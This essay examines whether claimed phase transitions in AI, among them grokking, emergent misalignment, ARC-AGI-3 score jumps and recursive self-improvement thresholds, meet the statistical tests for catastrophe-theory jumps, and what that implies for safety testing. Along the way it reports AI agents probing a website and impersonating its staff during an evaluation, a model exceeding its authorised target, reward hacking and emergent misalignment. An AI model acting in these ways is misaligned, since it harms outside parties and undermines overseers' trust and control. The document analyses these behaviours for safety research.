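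The noise also determines whether hysteresis is visible. With b = 3 and σ² = 2, the system takes about 17 units of time on average to move between troughs. With σ² = 0.5, it takes more than 10,000. If an experimenter swept a from −3 to 3 and back, taking 1,000 units each way, the noisier system would switch near a = 0 in both directions, while the quieter one would switch at clearly different values of a. Both systems are cusps, so a lack of visible hysteresis counts against a cusp only if the experimenter also knows how strong the noise is.

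### Comparing a cusp with smooth rivals

To fit Cobb's model, a researcher supplies the measured variables, and a program estimates how much each contributes to a, b and x. At Gartree, the data could have shown whether sickness should count as much as governor's applications in the tension score. The researcher still has to choose which records to include.

Cobb proposed three tests. The cusp should fit much better than a straight-line regression, the measured variables should have coefficients clearly different from zero, and at least 10% of the cases should fall where the model has two resting states. A straight line is an easy rival to beat, so P. A. I. Hartelman later suggested a harder one, the logistic curve

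x = 1/(1 + e^(−a/b²))

This S-shaped curve can be made as steep as needed to fit the data, but it has only one value of x for each pair of controls. If it fits as well as the cusp, the data are not evidence for two resting states. *Realizing stock market crashes* (2013) compares the cusp with the same curve on stock returns, for the same reason.

Grasman and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a Dutch survey in which people rated, on a five-point scale, their agreement that the government should force companies to share profits with workers as much as with shareholders. Left-right political orientation was the main normal factor, and political involvement was the splitting factor. The table compares three models for 1,387 respondents. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, measures how poorly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable number, so lower is better.

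| Model | BIC | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4018.5 | 0.13 |
| Logistic curve | 3985.9 | 0.16 |
| Cusp | 3660.4 | −0.10 |

The cusp has by far the best BIC. Its lead of 325.5 over the logistic curve converts, by a standard approximation, to odds of about 10⁷⁰ to 1. But it has the worst explained variance, with a negative score that seems impossible. Grasman and colleagues explain that a cusp can predict two values at once, so their program measures each error from the nearer peak. When the density is lopsided, readings can lie further from its peak than from the overall average, which makes the score negative. They suggest ignoring this measure, and they seem right. In a test on 50 artificial cases drawn from a cusp, the logistic curve scored better than the true cusp model on explained variance but worse on BIC.

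The odds are much weaker as evidence of a jump. By the counts on the paper's diagnostic plot, only 52 of the 1,387 people, under 4%, fell in the region with two resting states. This is well short of Cobb's 10%, which Grasman and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. For those 52 people to account for the cusp's whole lead, each of their answers would have to be about 25 times as probable under the cusp as under the logistic model. It seems more likely that most of the lead came from the other 96%, for whom the fitted cusp has a single, lopsided peak that may fit answers on a five-point scale better than a bell curve does. A logistic model with lopsided errors would be a fairer comparison.

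Grasman and colleagues don't treat a good fit as definite evidence. They also want to see the qualitative signs of a cusp and a theory that gives some reason to expect a potential.

### Methods that reward the wrong answer

Other methods had less chance of rejecting a false cusp. In 1987 *Gemcat*, by Oliva, Desarbo and colleagues, offered a general way to estimate any catastrophe model from several measured variables. For a cusp, the method, GEMCAT, squares a + bx − x³ for each reading and looks for the coefficients that make the total smallest. But a + bx − x³ is zero at the hump as well as at the troughs. With a = 0 and b = 3, the hump is at x = 0, so a reading there counts as a perfect fit, while a reading of x = 1 has an error of 4. Under Cobb's density with σ² = 2, x = 1 is about 3.5 times as likely as x = 0. GEMCAT therefore counts readings as good fits when they should be rare under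 a cusp model. Grasman and colleagues found that 11 of the 50 artificial cases published with the method were in unstable states.

They also report that the original significance tests were invalid, because the statistical theory behind them excludes the points where a cusp folds. A later version, GEMCAT II, replaced those tests with resampling, which refits the model to many altered copies of the data, but this doesn't correct the method's bias toward unstable states.

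Another fault of Stephen Guastello's polynomial regression is that it predicts the change in a variable between two occasions partly from its value on the first. Suppose the two values are unrelated random numbers with the same spread. A high first value will usually be followed by a fall, because the second value is likely to be nearer the average. The first value therefore accounts for half the variance of the change, even though the two values are unrelated. Ralph Alexander and colleagues pointed this out in 1992. In his reply, Guastello showed that his method could give a figure of 0.55 for purely random data, and argued from chaos theory that the random numbers really did fit a catastrophe. If random numbers count as a catastrophe, it is hard to imagine what data could refute one. Grasman and colleagues call his reading of chaos theory misguided.

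Psychologists still fit and use cusps, but apparently as a small specialism. Chow, Witkiewitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Cusp Catastrophe Model as Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Mixture Structural Equation Models*, attributed the limited use of catastrophe models partly to the difficulty of fitting and comparing them. Grasman's *cusp-package*, the software's manual, had reached version 2.3.8 by August 2024 but still labelled the logistic comparison "experimental". In July 2026, van der Meer, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Cascades Across the Visual Field*, presented a model built around a cusp to explain how people's interpretations of several ambiguous images influence one another. Two of the five authors also wrote the 2009 paper on fitting cusps, so the talk is weak evidence of wider interest.

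### Why one steep curve proves little

Most claims of a jump in AI rest on a steeply rising graph, without a fitted model. Han van der Maas, who used catastrophe theory to study how children's reasoning develops, explains in the Santa Fe Institute's *Transitions in complex systems* that a smooth acceleration and a true jump can produce exactly the same series of measurements. This is because even a ball that has lost its trough takes time to roll to the next one.

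One of his examples is a patient who gradually stopped taking antidepressants without knowing the schedule. A statistical test found a jump in weekly symptoms at 18 weeks, with p = 0.005. The small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that nothing changed, but it is much weaker evidence that the patient crossed a fold rather than getting worse quickly but smoothly.

Van der Maas distinguishes a smooth response from a jump by holding the control fixed halfway through the rise. A system that responds smoothly stays at its intermediate value, while one that is jumping continues to the new resting state. An AI researcher could do this with a control such as the amount of data. The test doesn't work for a single training run with fixed settings, because only the weights are changing, and stopping their updates would freeze any network, whether or not it had reached a resting state.

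Averaging scores over many networks can also hide whether each network jumped or improved gradually. Suppose every network in one group improves along the same S-shaped curve, with its score after t steps given by 1/(1 + e^(−(t − 240)/10)). In a second group, each network jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step, at a time that varies from one network to the next. If the fraction of networks that have jumped by step t is given by the same formula, the two groups have the same average score at every step. At step 240 the average is 0.5 in both, but every network in the first group scores 0.5, while half the networks in the second score 0 and half score 1. A histogram of the individual scores would show this difference.

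It is also easy to mistake a gradual change for a jump. Suppose training succeeds 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time at five increasing model sizes. The chance of success rises in equal steps, so there is no jump at any size. But if a laboratory trains only one model of each size, there is still a 57% chance that every failed model will be smaller than every successful one, which would look like a perfect threshold.

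### Two outcomes from the same settings

Zhao and colleagues avoided both mistakes by training 80 copies of the same model. The copies split into groups on MMLU loss but not on ordinary training loss, so the researchers weren't finding groups in everything they measured.

The data could also have failed to show bimodality. Van der Maas often looked for two peaks in children's arithmetic scores, expecting a transition, and never found anything convincing. He says this made him rethink his hypothesis. He considers two peaks necessary but not sufficient for such a transition, because a quick, smooth improvement also leaves most people either before or after it at any given moment. Networks that learn at different speeds could produce two peaks in the same way. If so, the unsuccessful copies should catch up with further training. If they stay where they are, the case for two resting states is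 much stronger.

With too few copies, an experimenter can miss one of the two groups. If 10% of networks succeed, for example, five copies will all fail 59% of the time.

Psychologists have also tested whether people can stay in the middle range. Van der Maas and his colleagues suspected that people doing simple choice tasks can either guess quickly, getting about 50% right, or look properly, getting almost everything right. They paid participants according to how close their accuracy came to 75%. If people could adjust their accuracy freely, they could have settled there. Instead they switched between guessing and looking, so only their average was intermediate. AI researchers could similarly start networks at intermediate solutions and check whether they stay there.

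### Running the change backwards

A more ambitious test came from a theory of grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), by Varma, Shah and colleagues, proposed that a network can solve a task either by memorising its examples or by learning a general rule. Weight decay favours whichever method gives confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights as examples are added, while the weights needed for the rule stay the same size. With invented numbers, if memorising needs 1 unit of weight per 100 examples and the rule needs 20 units in total, weight decay favours the rule only above 2,000 examples.

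This led to a prediction that could easily have failed. A network that has already grokked should stop using the rule and go back to memorising if its training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues tested this on modular arithmetic, and networks that had answered unseen examples perfectly did become bad at them, which they called "ungrokking". The smaller set of examples came from the original one, so the networks didn't lose the rule through having to learn something new.

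Ungrokking shows that the change is reversible, but not that it reverses at a different number of examples, as hysteresis requires. To test that, researchers would need to measure two thresholds, one by starting networks with the rule and gradually removing examples, and the other by starting networks with memorised answers and gradually adding examples. If the rule disappeared below 1,500 examples but appeared only above 2,500, the thresholds would differ by 1,000.

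The theory predicts no such gap once the networks have settled. At the critical number of examples the two methods incur the same weight-decay penalty, and on either side weight decay favours the one with the smaller penalty, which is the Maxwell rule. A lasting gap would therefore count against the simplest version of the theory, even though it would be stronger evidence for a cusp.

Slow training could produce a false gap, because networks take longer to grok near the threshold. Psychologists have met this problem in experiments where people watch two pairs of flashing lights whose spacing gradually changes. The motion people see switches between horizontal and vertical, and the switch is delayed whether the spacing is increasing or decreasing. Some of that delay could be the time people take to report the switch, so Van der Maas and his colleagues let them answer only at the end of each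 trial and varied how long the trials lasted. The equivalent test for networks would be to train longer at each number of examples and see whether the gap shrinks towards zero.

Varma and colleagues also predicted and then observed "semi-grokking", in which a network trained near the critical number of examples improves late, but only to a middling accuracy. If those networks had settled, no range of accuracy is inaccessible, which counts against a simple two-state picture. The middling accuracy could still fit a mixed state like the one Rubin and colleagues derived, in which some parts of the network have changed and others haven't.

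### Gradual change behind a flat score

Nanda and colleagues measured the hidden progress that came before grokking. Their network added numbers modulo 113, and its final method relied on a few sine and cosine waves. The researchers could therefore remove everything except those waves and see how well the network did. They could also remove only the waves and see whether it still remembered its training examples.

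In their main run, the network memorised the training examples in roughly the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). From then until about epoch 9,400, it built up the wave method while accuracy on unseen examples remained poor. It then discarded the memorised answers, and accuracy rose until around epoch 14,000. Building the wave method therefore took longer than the rise in accuracy that followed.

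This refutes the idea that the network suddenly discovers the rule when its accuracy rises, but not every claim of a jump, because a cusp also allows gradual change beforehand. In the worked example with b = 3, x drifts from −2.10 to −1 before it jumps. The result is stronger evidence against a jump if the order parameter is the strength of the wave method, since that strength passed through intermediate values for thousands of epochs. But the network was still changing then, so the run can't show whether it could have settled at any of those values.

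Anyone who claims a jump therefore has to specify which variable jumped. The same run can support the claim that the network's accuracy jumped and contradict the claim that its method did, or the reverse.

### A small model of Shakespeare

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* names several variables. Noah Hong and Tao Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint they generated text and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. They reported that several measures changed together around epochs 230–250, including the average length of correct words, which rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the loss remained smooth.

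Their main order parameter is the index of dispersion. They cut the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. They took a value of 1 to mean that correct words occurred at random, and a lower value to mean that some hidden order spaced them evenly. During training, the index for correct words fell from about 1 to below 1, while the index for incorrect words rose from below 1 to about 1. They called this a "dispersion flip".

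The flip can occur without any hidden order. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. Because every window has exactly 21 words, the index is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones.

| Share of correct words | Index for correct words | Index for incorrect words |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Any model that goes from mostly wrong words to mostly right ones will show the flip, however gradually it improves. The paper's other main statistic measures how far the counts depart from the same random baseline, so it should also rise for correct words and fall for incorrect ones as p increases. A temporary drop in p could also explain the first index's brief return towards 1. Since changes in p alone could produce all these results, the agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it first appears.

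The measures also have some of the same problem as all-or-nothing scores. By default, the model always printed its most probable next character. If "o" narrowly overtakes the only other likely character after "y", the printed text changes completely although the model has barely changed. This would produce a smooth loss alongside a sudden change in the text.

Hong and Hong also point out that the variety of incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then collapsed, which they interpret as the network crossing a barrier between two states. But there are 26 possible one-letter strings, 676 of two letters and 17,576 of three. A model that begins to write longer words has many more ways to get them wrong, so the number of different errors could rise and then fall without any barrier.

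The timing is also less precise than claimed. The paper puts the jump at epochs 230–250 but describes a snapshot at epoch 300 as "approaching transition" and one at epoch 350 as in the "transition band".

Hong and Hong looked mainly for one of the five signs, a sudden jump. They ran five seeds, too few to establish bimodality, and mostly reported averages. They trained in only one direction, so they couldn't detect hysteresis. They left to future work whether the change sharpens in larger models and whether it is first-order or continuous, the tests that could most clearly have shown the name to be wrong.

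### When narrow training spreads

The other case, emergent misalignment, matters more for safety. It occurs when developers fine-tune a language model (train it further) on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, and the model begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch looked for the point during fine-tuning when this happens.

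They first compared the whole distribution of the model's answers at different stages of training, without deciding in advance what kind of change to look for. They then described possible order parameters in plain English, such as how aligned or how wordy an answer is, and had another language model judge the answers, to estimate how much of the total change each description captured. If alignment had accounted for almost none of it, calling the event a transition in alignment would have been misleading. The behaviour also changed later than the peak in the gradient norm, a measure of how steeply the loss slopes, would suggest, so a monitor that relied on that peak alone would have dated the change too early.

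This method is better than choosing one convenient score, but it only shows where the change is fastest, not whether it is discontinuous. If a model's rate of bad answers rose from 0% to 40% along a smooth S-shaped curve, comparing successive stages would still find the largest difference somewhere in the middle, where the curve is steepest.

Arnold and Lörch's analysis is therefore mainly a test for rapid change. Tracking a model as it is fine-tuned in one direction can't reveal hysteresis. A mixture of good and bad answers from one model also isn't the bimodality that a cusp requires, since a model that gives bad answers 20% of the time may be in a single stable state. To look for two states, researchers would have to fine-tune many copies of the model on the same data and see whether their rates of bad answers fell into separate groups.

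Researchers could test for hysteresis by using the share of harmful examples in the training data as the control. They would raise it in small steps, training the same model until its behaviour settled at each step, and then lower it the same way. Suppose the model turned bad at 30% harmful examples but recovered only below 10%, and longer training didn't close the gap. Returning to a share just under 30% then wouldn't be enough to undo the change. If the model changed at the same share in both directions, the shift might still be steep, but a developer could reverse it by returning to the earlier mixture.

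## What a claimed jump supports in an argument about AI risk

A developer who could undo a dangerous change in a model would still prefer to see it coming. Barez and colleagues argue that phase transitions make this difficult. Laid out step by step, their argument, a relative of Steinhardt's about trends that break, is:

1. AI systems undergo phase transitions.
2. An ability can therefore appear after a small increase in model size or training time.
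3. Developers judge a future model by testing smaller models, or earlier snapshots of the same one.
4. Those tests therefore give limited assurance that the finished model will lack a hazardous ability.

The step from the first premise to the second depends on what "phase transition" means. Barez and colleagues use the term broadly and don't require suddenness, so a transition in their sense could take half of a training run, and tests along the way would show it happening.

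A transition in the strict sense doesn't establish the second premise either, because such a transition can be easy to forecast. Water at sea level boils at 100°C, for example, and Rubin and colleagues calculated the noise level at which their networks would change. The second premise needs its own evidence, and Barez and colleagues phrase it as a condition ("if a capability can appear...").

### How fast is too fast

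Suppose a model's success rate at a dangerous task follows a smooth S-shaped curve (a logistic curve in the logarithm of computation), and tripling the computation raises it from 1% to 50%. A developer who tests again only after a tenfold increase will see the rate go from 1% to 99%. A developer who tests after every 50% increase will see 1%, 5%, 23%, 62% and 90%, and so will get some warning. The safety argument therefore depends on whether the change is fast compared with the gap between tests, not on whether it is discontinuous.

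The distinction does matter for how to respond. If the change is fast but smooth, more frequent tests will catch it partway. If a resting state has vanished, more frequent tests will only show more precisely when the jump happened, and the developer needs another measure that changes before the jump. If there is also hysteresis, restoring the previous settings won't undo the change. A steep rise alone doesn't establish that a resting state has vanished or that there is hysteresis.

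Developers should test a finished model before they release it, but that isn't enough, because a model can cause trouble earlier. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report on three events in October 2026, when AI agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff during somebody else's alignment evaluation. The agents got no private data, but a safety test still affected an outside organisation.

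The argument is strongest without any physics. Some abilities have appeared in less training than takes place between two tests. Nobody can yet reliably predict which ability will do so next, and some abilities would be dangerous. A pass on one test is therefore weak evidence about a model with much more training. Induction heads support the first claim well. In the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied, they formed over perhaps 1–2% of training, so a developer who ran 15 evenly spaced tests would have at most one in that window. But induction heads are not dangerous in themselves, and the argument shows only that a pass can't rule out a dangerous jump, not that one is likely.

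### Whether anyone can see it coming

Some forecasting methods already work in part. Barez and colleagues report that Jones and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of queries to estimate how often a model would give harmful answers over up to 1,000 times more queries. Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores in training while the quality users see falls. Given one case that would go on to reward hacking and one that wouldn't, their method would rank them correctly about 82% of the time. Both results are useful, but neither predicts what new ability a larger model will have, because the first concerns a model that already exists and the second a known kind of failure.

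Changes inside a network sometimes come before changes in behaviour. In one kind of language model, attention heads that follow grammatical relations formed before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing those heads delayed the improvement. A developer watching the heads would have had some warning of the improvement.

However, Barez and colleagues say that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, as it was in Nanda and colleagues' study of grokking. Warning signs are easy to find in hindsight. If a researcher checks 20 unrelated signals, and each has a 10% chance of moving before the jump by coincidence, there is an 88% chance that at least one will look like a warning. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the signal beforehand. Barez and colleagues propose that developers also set an acceptable range for the signal and decide what to do if it leaves that range, such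 as returning to an earlier snapshot of the model. They know of no published system that does all of this at scale.

### Catastrophe theory in a paper on AI risk

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, cites Zeeman's *Scientific American* article and Thom's book, and uses their mathematics to connect a jump with the probability of disaster. In the model, an AI system has a state x, which could be its degree of misalignment, and a control α that varies at random. The system rests near x = 0 and does no harm until α passes a critical value, when it jumps to a large x and causes a loss. Perrier's theorem is that the probability of a sufficiently large loss is effectively the probability of crossing this threshold. If so, a developer could limit the risk of catastrophe by keeping α well below the threshold.

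The proof assumes that x becomes infinite just past the threshold, and even then the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose there is a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, and the loss at a distance d past it is 1/d, with d equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The loss exceeds 100 only if d is below 0.01, which has a probability of 0.1%. The proof reverses this inequality and counts every d above 0.01, which gives 9.9%.

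Perrier's main example, the fold x³ − αx, has a different problem. When α is positive, it has a trough at √(α/3), which starts at zero and grows slowly, so nothing becomes infinite. When α is negative, supposedly the safe side of the threshold, it has no trough and therefore no resting state.

The citation contributes a picture and a formula, but no evidence that an AI system has such a potential. Perrier offers no data and doesn't settle what α measures, suggesting computing resources, power or the strength of adversarial attacks. The paper introduces its jumps by citing the power laws that relate a model's loss to its size, but those laws are smooth. Perrier advises staying away from the critical parameters if somebody can identify them. This is sensible, but it follows from assuming that a dangerous threshold exists. Sussmann and Zahler similarly said that cusp models only restated a discontinuity.

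### One benchmark and an index of many

Most claims of sudden progress rest on benchmark scores. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, requires a model to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve every game. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

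"Step function" is stronger than the scores justify, because other models came in between. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about 30%. These are also separate models from two companies, not a single system with a slowly varied control parameter, and successive models can differ because their developers intended them to. OpenAI reports that in another test Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. That change is also steep, but better training explains it more simply than a phase transition does.

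The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. A steady index and a soaring benchmark are compatible, because Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark's scores, and some of the curves are steep. With invented numbers, suppose the expected score on a benchmark is

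1/(1 + e^(−0.8(E − 165)))

where E is the model's ECI. A model at 158 scores 0.4% and a model at 165 scores 50%. At 14 points a year, the difference takes six months, and nothing has jumped.

An index can also hide real jumps, just as a network's average loss can. Suppose an index averages 50 benchmarks, and every two weeks a different benchmark goes from 0 to 100 overnight. The index rises two points at a time for about two years, and on a graph it looks like a straight line. Epoch's index is more sophisticated than an average, but it still gives each model a single number. Sol and Opus 5 have almost the same ECI (161.1 and 161.6), although Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the index, says the method can detect rapid accelerations in capability. This is plausible when many abilities accelerate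 at once, but a single dangerous ability could still jump while the index rises smoothly.

Acceleration is also different from a jump in level. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. At those rates, the index is still on the old trend on the day of the change and about 7 points above it a year later. A forecaster who extended the old trend three months past the change would be wrong by less than 2 points. If the index had jumped by 7 points overnight, the same forecast would have been wrong by 7 points immediately.

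Epoch's figures contain one better candidate for a jump in level. Between June and December 2024, the highest score rose 12.7 points, from 130.0 to 142.7, compared with 12.4 points in the whole of the following year. During those months, OpenAI released its first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. There were too few releases to distinguish a jump from several months of steep growth, but the new kind of model would be an obvious cause of a jump.

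Astra's largest jump on ARC-AGI-3 required no training. ARC Prize also tested it with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for Sol. Some news coverage then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch story made this comparison.

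This is a bad comparison between models, but the difference between harnesses is not just a scoring artefact, because Astra actually solved more games. A developer who tests a model in one harness and releases it in another could miss a dangerous ability even if the weights never change. This risk has nothing to do with phase transitions, and it supports the safety argument's conclusion at least as well as grokking does.

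### A threshold with a number attached

People also talk about thresholds and explosions when they discuss the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical threshold above which AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of researchers and computing power stopped growing. The threshold is passed if making algorithms 1% more efficient, meaning that they reach the same ability with less computation, raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%.

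Rearranged, the condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this ratio at 1. The second is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point. The third is how strongly the ECI responds to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 (doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points). The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra ECI point has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

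Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on the second quantity, so they made a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9% per point. The product is then about 0.56, so the loop isn't strong enough to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

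Changing the inputs shows how uncertain this is. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, and a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain over 16 points | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.28 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.18 |

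The last row crosses the threshold, but it probably overstates the case. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain "very likely" too high, and research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the first quantity. Still, published estimates do not yet show which side of the threshold the industry is on.

Better data could settle the question. AI companies could publish the growth of their algorithmic efficiency and what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI researchers. They could also randomly assign different models to teams and measure how much research each team completes. Cunningham and colleagues treat Opus 4.8 as one point better than Opus 4.7, so a gain of more than 15% from the newer model would meet their condition, while a gain of 3% would count against it. Epoch's later table puts the gap at 1.8 points, which would raise the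 required gain to about 32%, so one pair of models would not be enough. An experimenter could allow for this by using models further apart in capability.

Crossing this threshold would not produce a jump. Suppose efficiency is tripling each year, and a 1% improvement starts to raise the rate of further improvement by 1.1%. After a year, efficiency would be growing 3.4-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold if the figure were 0.9%. The two paths would separate slowly at first, although the faster one would eventually run away if the 1.1% figure stayed constant.

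The pace of progress would probably change. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits further progress. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, making one of them ten times cheaper cuts the total by 45%. Making it free would save only another 5% of the original total. A rapid acceleration could therefore be real and still stop soon afterwards.

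Cunningham and colleagues conclude, much as Barez and colleagues do, that sudden increases in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Their version is more useful to a developer or regulator, who can track the product as it moves from 0.56 towards 1. To say how far a model is from Perrier's threshold, they would first have to decide what α is.

### What a mistake would cost

Developers who trust a borrowed law too much may test the wrong things. If they believe an ability appears only above a certain model size, they may skip dangerous-ability tests on smaller models, even though better data or further training can move that threshold. If they expect a cusp, they may wait for recovery to slow, as it does before a jump under the delay rule, but they will get no such warning if the jump follows the Maxwell rule.

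Ignoring a hazard because somebody described it loosely would be just as much of a mistake. A reviewer might be right that a company's "phase transition" is only a steep, smooth curve, but that wouldn't make the model any safer to release. In the earlier example, the model's success rate at a dangerous task still went from 1% to 99% between two tests.

How much precaution a claimed jump can justify depends on what the precaution costs. If an extra round of tests costs $1 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, it is worthwhile if the chance of that harm is above one in 1,000. Evidence that abilities sometimes appear between tests may be enough to justify the extra round. A pause that costs $500 million and prevents the same harm is worthwhile only if the chance is above one in two. Justifying the pause this way requires an estimate of how likely a dangerous jump is, and calling the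 jump a phase transition doesn't provide one.
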